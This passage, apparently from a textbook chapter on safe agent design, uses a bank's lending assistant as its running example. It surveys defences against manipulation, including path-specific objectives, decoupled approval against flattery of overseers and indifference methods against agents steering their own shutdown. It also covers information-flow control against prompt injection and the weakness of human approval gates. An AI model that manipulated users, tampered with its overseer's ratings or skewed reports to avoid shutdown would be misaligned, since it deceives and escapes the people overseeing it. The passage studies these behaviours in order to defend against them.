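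These results seem to contradict the robot experiments, where the fixed penalty did worse than most of the constrained methods. A likely reason is that some harm is unavoidable in many dilemmas. If the budget is below the least possible harm, no policy satisfies it. If the budget is higher, the constraint doesn't reward reducing harm once it is within the budget, whereas a penalty always favours less harm. The penalty's weight also has to suit the task, and Rosen and colleagues describe their version as expert reward shaping. The experiment therefore suggests that a budget is a poor way to express "do the least harm possible", which is a different demand from keeping harm below a limit.

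### When people's labels define the cost

In all these experiments the simulator reports the cost directly, such as a collision or a death. A language model's letters carry no such signal. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets one from human judgements. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a language model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label each response as safe or unsafe. One network learns a reward R from the first set of comparisons. Another learns a cost C from the harm judgements, with positive values for unsafe responses and negative values for safe ones. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to

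maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt and y the model's response.

This has the form of a constrained MDP and keeps one of its advantages, since developers can set the limit on harm separately from the reward for helpfulness instead of asking raters to weigh the two in a single judgement. But the cost function is now a learned value, so any mistake in it is also a mistake in the constraint. If the raters don't notice that a friendly letter misleads applicants about the interest rate, the cost network will probably learn to score such letters as safe. Training can also lead the assistant towards letters that the cost network wrongly scores as safe, because these earn reward without counting towards the limit on harm.

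Negative costs weaken the limit further. If nine letters each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the constraint holds, although the tenth letter may be seriously harmful. A designer can prevent this by giving every safe response a cost of zero, but the result would still depend on which responses the network classifies as safe.

The bank's limit on wrongful refusals could also depend on learned values. The bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid, so it needs another way to decide which refusals were wrongful. A model trained on past officers' decisions would bring their judgements, and possibly their prejudices, into the constraint. The bank could instead count a refusal as wrongful whenever the applicant met its published lending criteria. That test requires no learned values, but it misses anyone the criteria unfairly exclude.

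## Removing the incentive to manipulate people

A budget for harm works only if somebody can measure the harm, and manipulation is unusually hard to measure. A bank can check a refusal against its published criteria, but it has no comparable test for whether a letter changed an applicant's mind in an acceptable way. Designers can instead change the agent's objective so that altering people's preferences no longer raises its score.

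### Why changing people can pay

An agent that earns reward when people accept, click or approve can gain by offering them something that suits them better, or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy. The standard example is recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes lead to more engagement than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Everitt and colleagues add that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest that a personal assistant that learns from satisfaction ratings might similarly turn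 its user, gradually, into someone who gives high ratings to everything.

Simulated recommenders have learned to manipulate users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) analyses this behaviour in terms of control incentives. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the paper's simulated recommender polarized users with its early recommendations, then succeeded more consistently by catering to their polarized tastes.

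In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users' preferences into one region, where their choices were less random. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon does not remove the problem. They designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users in this way.

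### The path through the person

Applied to the lending assistant, the graphical test for a control incentive finds a path through the applicant's preferences:

letter → applicant's preferences → acceptance → reward.

The theorem behind the test covers a single decision, but Carey (2024) extends it to multiple decisions in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The designer picks one decision, treats the others as chance events, and looks for a path from the chosen decision. If there is no such path, the agent has no control incentive at that decision, whatever policy it follows at the others.

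The result depends on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. If the designer treats the whole learner as the agent and reward as its goal, the diagram has a path through the future state. The path disappears if the designer counts only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with that estimate as its goal. Changing the description this way doesn't change the machine or any harm it does to the people it influences.

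The assistant's letters will always affect the people who read them, so the designer has to prevent any resulting change in an applicant's preferences from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. The recommender still earns more reward by choosing posts that suit the user, but not by changing the user's opinions. For this to work, the model has to predict what the user would click if their opinions hadn't been changed. One way is to train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw only that post.

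### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a situation delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political views are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of them, or designers may not be the right people to write one. In other cases, such as the market price of a share, the law forbids deliberate influence. The method does not require anyone to say which preferences are good, so it needs no learned values on that question.

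Let Z be the delicate part of the state and S the rest, which Farquhar and colleagues call robust. Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and π the policy it expects to follow afterwards. The path-specific objective is to choose the action a that maximizes

E[U(π, a, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

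In a simulator, the calculation works as follows:

1. The designer draws the causal diagram and marks the delicate variables.
2. At each decision, the software simulates the default action and records how the delicate variables develop.
3. For each candidate action, it simulates the rest of the task again, but gives the delicate variables their recorded values.
4. It adds up the reward in each of these simulations, and training favours the action with the highest expected total.

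Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective removes the control incentive over Z. Using the recorded values amounts to deleting the arrows from the agent's actions to later values of Z, and the arrows from S to Z, through which an action could affect Z indirectly. This leaves no path from the action to Z, so the graphical test rules out the incentive. Like MONA's incentive theorem, this result is about what training rewards, but the network can still represent a policy that manipulates people.

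### Four messages to an applicant

Suppose each accepted loan is worth 100 to the bank. Applicants who get an honest message accept half the time, so that message scores 50 on average. A pressuring message costs 5 and makes applicants anxious, which raises acceptance to 80%, so it scores 80 − 5 = 75. An assistant with the ordinary objective therefore sends the pressuring message.

Now suppose the applicant's preferences are delicate and the honest message is the default. The assistant has to score both messages as if the applicant had the preferences the honest message would produce. In this calculation, the pressuring message leads to acceptance only half the time, and 5 is still subtracted from its score. It scores 45 and the honest message scores 50, so the assistant sends the honest one. The table adds two variations.

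| Message | Ordinary score | Score with preferences held at their default |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 50 |
| Pressuring, costs 5 | 75 | 45 |
| Honest, with a better loan | 55 | 55 |
| Pressuring, saves 5 | 85 | 55 |

The better loan costs the bank 10 more per applicant, but 65% of applicants accept it without any change in their preferences. The loan keeps its full score, so the assistant still has a reason to serve applicants well. The capability cost is the money the bank could have made through pressure, which is 25 per applicant if the only available messages are the honest one and the costly pressuring one.

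The last row shows the method's main weakness, which is that an assistant with no incentive to manipulate people can still manipulate them. If the pressuring message saves 5, perhaps because it is a ready-made template, it scores 55 and beats the plain honest message. The assistant then sends it to save money, and 80% of applicants accept under pressure, the same share as if pressure had been the aim.

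Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and add a third condition. The delicate state must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people live among competing attempts to influence them. But the posts that interest a user most may also be the ones that would radicalize that user, in which case a recommender optimized only to interest people would radicalize them without aiming to. A single example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that one is stable.

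### Two simulated tests

In the simpler of the two experiments, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river to clear the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. When the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed, pushing brings no benefit, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

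Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then it took the short path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to changes it did not seek. The flexibility is less attractive in lending, because if a letter accidentally frightened an applicant, an assistant of this kind could then sell them products that frightened people tend to buy.

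The other experiment used the simulated news service in which population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the service shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate but loyalty as robust, because a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders the outer loop copies, so that it counted the clicks users would have made with their default interests. This applies the method to selection, which myopic training does not control.

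Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less than with the ordinary score. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Interests still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, because the simulation's design makes it unstable.

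### Oracles, approval and shutdown

Several earlier proposals have the same structure. Each identifies something the agent should not use as a means and scores the agent as if its action had not affected that thing.

Stuart Armstrong proposed counterfactual oracles to deal with predictions that make themselves true. Everitt and colleagues have also used causal diagrams to study whether a question-answering system has an incentive to influence the world with its answers. Suppose a bank asks such a system what share of depositors will withdraw their savings next month. If the system publishes a forecast of 60%, it might cause a panic that makes the forecast correct, but a forecast of 5% would also have come true. A reward for accuracy does not distinguish between the two answers.

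Armstrong's design occasionally erases the answer at random before anyone reads it. The system is rewarded for accuracy only when the answer is erased, and gets a fixed reward otherwise. Its best answer is therefore the share of people who would withdraw if nobody saw the forecast, which is 5%. In terms of path-specific objectives, the readers' reaction is delicate, and the default is that nobody sees an answer. The drawback is that the answer may be wrong once people act on it, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read it.

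Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, protects the overseer's ratings, which a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

Suppose the overseer rates honest reports 5 and flattering ones 3, but receiving flattery makes the overseer add 10 to any rating. Under ordinary training, flattery earns 13 and honesty 5. Under decoupled approval, if the agent flatters half the time, this effect adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action the agent asks about. Honesty then averages 10 and flattery 8, so training favours honesty by 2 points, just as it would if flattery did not affect the overseer.

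The proof is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating and c the distortion caused by the action the agent carries out. Training changes the policy in proportion to the rating times ∇log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws the two actions independently, the expected change is

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

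The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to one, so the distortion has no effect on average. In a simulated 3D world, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, while agents with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well on the task.

The argument holds only if the distortion is the same for every action k the agent might ask about. If flattery made the overseer favor flattering reports in particular, the distortion would depend on k and would not cancel. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break this assumption.

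Indifference methods deal with an agent's incentive to influence whether people shut it down. Suppose the lending assistant writes a monthly report to its manager, who shuts the assistant down half the time after a frank report and a tenth of the time after a rosy one. If a month of operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0, the frank report has an expected value of 50 and the rosy one 90.

Under utility indifference, an agent that has to shut down receives compensation equal to what it would have expected to earn by continuing, so both reports score 100. Causal indifference, an idea of Jessica Taylor's, scores each report in two imagined cases and adds the results:

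E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

Here H = 1 means the manager lets the assistant continue, and H = 0 means the manager orders a shutdown. "Do" means the calculation sets H directly, regardless of the report. R_N is the normal reward, and R_S is 0 if the assistant shuts down when told to and negative if it does not. Both reports score 100 + 0. Carey describes this as a special case of a path-specific objective, with the manager's order as the delicate variable.

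Utility indifference makes the agent plan as if the shutdown order will never come, so it may hand its work to other programs that nobody can stop. Causal indifference also scores the agent on the case in which the order comes, so the agent has a reason to remain stoppable. Carey proves that causal indifference can produce an agent that people can safely shut down, but the proof assumes that indifference leaves the overseer well enough informed to know when to give the order. Even an agent with no incentive to mislead the overseer could violate that assumption by giving an overly optimistic report because it is quicker to write.

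### Choosing the default and estimating its effects

The designer has to decide how the delicate state would have developed without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options:

- Simulate a policy that people trust. This is the most principled option, but it needs a good model of the whole system.
- Write a rule for how the state usually changes by itself.
- Hold the state at its present value, which works if it would change little anyway.

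Any default removes the incentive as long as it does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, but a strange default can still lead to bad service. Suppose the bank's default is its old sales letter, which made applicants anxious. The honest message would then score 80 and the pressuring one 75, so the assistant would still have no reason to add pressure. But it would choose its offers for anxious people, and might recommend costly payment insurance to calm applicants. The incentive could return if the bank kept re-estimating the default from applicants influenced by the assistant's earlier letters.

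Experiments alone usually cannot measure the path-specific effect when an action has consequences over several steps. Suppose a letter prompts the applicant to phone the bank. The call settles some paperwork, which makes acceptance easier, and it also changes the applicant's opinion of borrowing. The path-specific score combines the paperwork that followed the actual letter with the opinion the applicant would have held after the default letter. No applicant can experience both calls, so no trial can measure the combination directly. Farquhar and colleagues cite a general theorem to this effect by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. A simulator can compute the combination, but only with a model of how people's preferences change.

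Carroll and colleagues show how to learn such a model from records of what a recommender offered and what users chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history. A formula that the designer supplies then converts these preferences into a probability for each possible choice. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the recorded choices. The designer can then use the model to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender before deploying it.

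In tests on simulated users, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and Carroll and colleagues expect that learning them could take much more data and a wider variety of recommenders.

### Penalizing predicted changes

Carroll and colleagues use their model to penalize changes in preferences instead of ignoring them. They compare a user's predicted preferences with two "safe" alternatives: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chose at random, which stands in for natural change. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three engagement scores, which rate the user's choices according to the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

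| Recommender | Valued by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender led users to choose things that were worth nothing to them by their original standards. The penalty reversed this but reduced measured engagement by about 30%. These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Training on the learned model instead gave similar results. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, although it overestimated the total of the unpenalized recommender's three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36.

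The lending example shows how a penalty differs from a path-specific objective. Suppose the bank subtracts λ points for every point by which changed preferences raise or lower the expected value of acceptances. Pressure raises that value by 30, so the pressuring message that costs 5 scores 75 − 30λ and the one that saves 5 scores 85 − 30λ. At λ = 1, these equal the path-specific scores of 45 and 55. Once λ exceeds 7/6, both pressuring messages score less than the honest message, so a strong enough penalty prevents pressure that a path-specific objective allows.

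Carey points out that the penalty also gives the agent a new control incentive over people's preferences, because the agent scores higher by keeping them near the baseline. A penalized recommender might steer users away from new interests they would have been glad to find. Carey favours path-specific objectives to prevent deliberate manipulation by the system itself, and penalties where the system should actively resist a change, such as a drift towards extremism that political content creators are trying to cause.

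### Informing and manipulating

Neither method distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion. Suppose many applicants wrongly believe that the loan carries a large fee. A message that corrects the mistake costs 2 and raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, for an ordinary score of 58. If the bank marks the applicant's whole state of mind as delicate, the correction scores 48, and the assistant leaves people misinformed. If the bank marks only preferences as delicate, and not beliefs about the loan, the assistant gains by correcting false beliefs but also by creating them, for example by understating the interest rate. To allow only the corrections, the bank would need a separate test of whether each statement is true.

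Manipulation is commonly defined as influence that is both intentional and covert. Researchers using causal models have made more progress on intention than on covertness. Carey's thesis distinguishes two tests of whether an agent intends to influence a variable, and the original pressuring message meets both under the ordinary objective. If the honest message had produced the same anxiety, it would have scored 80, and the assistant would not have needed to apply pressure. If the pressuring message had not affected preferences, it would have scored 45, and the assistant would not have chosen it. These tests identify the effect that made the message worth choosing, but they don't check whether the influence was covert, so an assistant that openly gave a good argument for borrowing could also meet them.

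Causal models with more than one decision-maker could help with the rest of the definition. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces these models to work by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, in which different agents make different decisions and have different goals. In such a model, the applicant could have their own goals and information instead of being just another variable on the path to the reward. The definition of manipulation could then depend on whether the letter helped the applicant decide well by their own standards. The designer would have to know those standards, a requirement that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid.

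Experiments with people have used a more practical definition. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with a hidden objective to steer each participant towards a particular harmful option and away from the best one. The model received the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Another version also received a list of established manipulation techniques.

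In that experiment, the incentive came from a prompt, which anyone who deploys a model can write. A path-specific objective governs only the reward used in training, so it would not remove an incentive that a bank's sales department later added to the assistant's instructions. Withholding data about applicants' personalities would not remove that incentive either, but it would give the assistant less information to use in manipulating them.

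## Controlling which information can reach which decision

A bank can also limit manipulation by controlling which information about applicants its assistant has when it writes to them. Similar controls can keep a stranger's document from directing the assistant's actions, and keep facts in one customer's file out of another customer's mail. All of these controls restrict information flow, the ways one part of a system can affect another.

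### Noninterference

The strictest restriction is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). In the version that Rushby gives in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), Ann does not interfere with Ben if nothing Ann does can influence what Ben later sees. Write α for everything that users have done so far, a for the next request, which comes from user v, and purge(α, v) for what is left of α after deleting the actions of everyone who must not influence v. The system is secure if, for every α and a,

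output(α, a) = output(purge(α, v), a).

Suppose Ann uploads a payslip to a bank's AI assistant, Ben asks it about interest rates, Ann reports an illness, and Ben then asks which loans he can have. Ben must get the same answer he would get if Ann had never contacted the bank. A rule that only stops Ben from opening Ann's file is weaker, because the assistant could still tell him what it read there. Rushby points out more generally that a system can follow such access rules to the letter and still be obviously insecure.

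Nobody can test every sequence of actions, but a result called the unwinding theorem reduces the problem to single steps. Call two states of the system alike for Ben if he cannot tell them apart. The system is secure for Ben if it meets three conditions:

- Ben's requests get the same output in any two states that are alike for him.
- Any action, taken in two states that are alike for Ben, leads to two states that are still alike for him.
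- An action by someone who must not influence Ben leads to a state that is alike for him to the one before it.

Deleting one of Ann's actions then makes no difference that Ben could notice, either immediately or after any number of later steps.

A language model that holds both customers' files in its context, the text it works from, can break the last condition, because any word in the context can affect any word of the output. Whether it does depends on the learned parameters. Giving each customer a separate session with a separate memory meets the condition whatever the learned parameters are, as long as the bank does not retrain the model on customers' conversations.

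Most useful systems need to let some information flow between parties. Rushby extends the definition to policies that let information pass only through a particular component. In his example from military security, information can move from "top secret" to "confidential" only through a trusted "downgrader", which controls what it releases. At the bank, a loan officer could act as the downgrader and decide which facts from an applicant's file may go to an employer.

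### Labels that travel with data

An agent that reads mail, searches files and sends letters mixes information from many sources, so its designers need to track where everything came from. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, describes a system that labels each piece of data when it arrives, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before every action.

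A secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

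A trust label records whether data came from a trusted source. A result is untrusted if any of the data used to produce it is untrusted. The label matters because language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. This problem is known as prompt injection.

These two kinds of label serve two of the bank's moral aims. The third aim in the table requires keeping personal data away from the component that writes to the applicant.

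| Moral aim | Flow that the architecture restricts |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steer the assistant | From untrusted text to the choice of actions |
| Private facts do not leave | From a customer's file to people who may not read it |
| The assistant cannot tailor pressure to a person | From personal data to the wording of letters |

Labels are difficult to use because they spread. If the assistant reads one letter from an applicant, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that letter, so the whole conversation must be labeled untrusted. A strict policy would then block every important action, including those the loan officer asked for.

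### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), defends against prompt injection by making the plan before any untrusted data arrives. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. According to Girrens and Wang's *SPA* (2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the data that the program handles. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the program.

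Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant to have the employer named in an applicant's letter confirm a salary. The work would go as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the officer's request. It writes a program that opens the letter, extracts the employer's name, looks up that employer's address in the bank's register and sends a standard enquiry.
2. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns a name.
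3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it.
4. Before the enquiry goes out, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for sending mail.

The letter cannot add a step to the program, whatever it contains. This holds for every setting of both models' parameters, because no text from the letter reaches the model that writes the program. But the letter still supplies the employer's name, and a false name would send the enquiry to the wrong firm. The interpreter records that the address depends on the letter, so a policy could require the officer to confirm it. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees therefore depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. The program may also be a poor one if the privileged model misunderstands the request.

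This kind of protection reduces what an agent can do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs such as CaMeL have lowered task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. These designs also process more text than defences that train a model to resist attacks.

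### What label tracking can and cannot enforce

Fides, from a team at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as a loop. At each turn, a planner takes the latest message and either queries the language model, calls a tool or finishes. The model's answer receives the combined label of everything in the model's input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the answer. A tool call goes ahead only if its labels satisfy the policy.

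Fides keeps the conversation's label from becoming stricter than necessary. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The model can also read the variable itself, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label and the agent loses access to some actions.

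Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Suppose the steps that the agent takes in a particular run together change the bank's database from d to g(d). Explicit secrecy requires that if two databases d₁ and d₂ have the same public entries, then so do g(d₁) and g(d₂). This prevents the steps from copying secrets into public entries, but secrets can still affect which steps the agent takes, and so which g applies.

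For example, an assistant might send Ann's file to the bank's debt advisers only if she has missed payments. The policy allows this because the advisers may read the file. Sending it raises their public count of open cases by one, whatever the file contains, so explicit secrecy holds. But if a colleague knows the rule and sees the count rise when the assistant handles Ann's application, they can work out that she has missed payments. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. It would amount to banning any action with publicly visible effects after the agent had used anything secret.

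They also work out which tasks remain possible. Let D be the set of situations an agent might face and S(d) the set of action sequences that complete the task in situation d. The task is data-independent if some sequence works in every situation:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can do it without reading them. Forwarding a summary is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. Scheduling a meeting only if one of the emails contains a request for it is data-dependent, and an agent that never reads the contents of its variables cannot do this reliably.

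Fides offers a compromise for such tasks, in which the quarantined model can only answer yes or no or choose from a short list. The policy can then treat the answer as safe to act on because it is so small. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information from the untrusted text, but ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so a designer would also have to limit the number of questions. The policy still blocks some tasks, as intended, such as opening a file and following whatever instructions it contains. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this form.

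The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and policies only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the simple agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while Fides completed 50% with policies. Hiding data in variables recovered about 8 of the 42 points that the simple agent lost under policies. Fides did worse than the simple agent on travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the simple agent grew to 16 points.

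In tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, while Costa and colleagues counted none that succeeded against any of the agents with policies. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against Fides, but the researchers inspected these and judged that they did not break the policy. The labels were unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism works when the labels are right, but it does not show how often a bank would get them right.

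### How often a person has to approve

Many deployed agents ask a person to approve each important action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to information-flow control, because an unprotected agent needs those approvals to be safe. They count every action that fails the policy check as one request for approval and assume the person agrees. They mainly measure the total approvals over all completed tasks and the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals each.

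They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every important action, while the other three ask only when an action fails the check. Their own design, Prudentia, extends Fides by telling the model what the policies and labels are, so that it can plan around them. These are the results with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
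|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and Fides 36.8, although Fides completed slightly more tasks overall (75.7% against 73.2%).

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of answering ten requests. This saves effort, but the user has to judge in advance everything the text might lead the agent to do.

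These measures assume that people approve the right things, and there is strong evidence that they often do not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. In a study that a research firm ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the study to justify a change to its product. Still, a guarantee that every risky action is "blocked or approved by a person" offers little protection if people approve almost everything.

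Anthropic responded by replacing most approvals with a trained classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. This is a large improvement, but the classifier relies on learned judgement and can't guarantee that it will block a dangerous command. Information-flow control instead reduces the number of approval requests, which might also help people pay attention to those that remain.

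*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that run commands on a computer, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It tracks which files and websites a command reads and updates the labels while the command runs. It sets file changes aside until it has checked them, and holds back any network request that would break the policy. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of technical tasks, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively.

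### Loosening labels

Agents that remember earlier work can also be influenced by untrusted documents they read in the past. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores results with their labels and shows the planner only descriptions of those results. It checks the whole plan before taking any action. In their tests, attacks never succeeded on AgentDojo and succeeded 0.2% of the time on a version with linked requests. But turning on the label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the loss came from plans in which outside information had to determine an important action, as it does in much legitimate work.

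Better system design can reduce such losses only up to a point. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents passing information to one another and measured the share of tool calls affected by sensitive labels. Labels spread less when more agents divided the work, when agents could communicate directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Some loss remained even with an ideal network for each task. The simulation used no language models and counted every affected call as a loss, so its figures do not predict how a real system would perform.

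Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. *APPA* (2026) similarly looks for a permitted way to continue when a policy blocks an action. It reports that between 64.2% and 91% of tasks were completed, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, though the tasks differed from those used to test Fides. Relaxing a label requires a judgement about who should know what. Kolluri and colleagues left general declassification out of Prudentia because whether it is appropriate often depends on the situation. A fixed rule can cover routine cases, such as letting an employer learn that an applicant has applied for a loan, but somebody has to decide that the rule is right.

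### What labels do not catch

Information that comes through a permitted route can still be false. An applicant's letter is a legitimate source for the applicant's account of events, but no label shows whether the account is true. In CaMeL and Fides, a misleading document cannot redirect the agent, but it can still distort a summary that a quarantined model writes. A policy can require every input to a summary to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant cannot summarize applicants' letters.

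Information can also leak through side channels, such as how long an action takes or the size of an encrypted message. Costa and colleagues exclude these channels from their model. Closing them usually requires more uniform behaviour, such as sending all replies at fixed times, which slows the service.

A labelling function assigns the labels. Microsoft's experimental version for the software site GitHub treats everything in a private project as trusted and everything in a public one as untrusted. This rule is practical, but a member of a private project can paste in text from anywhere. The designs discussed here also all trust the user. If a bank manager asks the assistant to pressure applicants, the request has the highest trust label, and the policies will let the assistant carry it out.

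### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

A barrier between personal data and the assistant's letters would help most if that data made AI much more persuasive. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). It reports 600 short online debates on social and political questions, in which 900 participants each debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

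The table compares each arrangement with debates between two people who had no such data. It shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

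The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal data. Assessing a data barrier requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain that they had made a calculation error. The corrected estimate is an increase of 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore compatible with personal data having a large effect or no effect.

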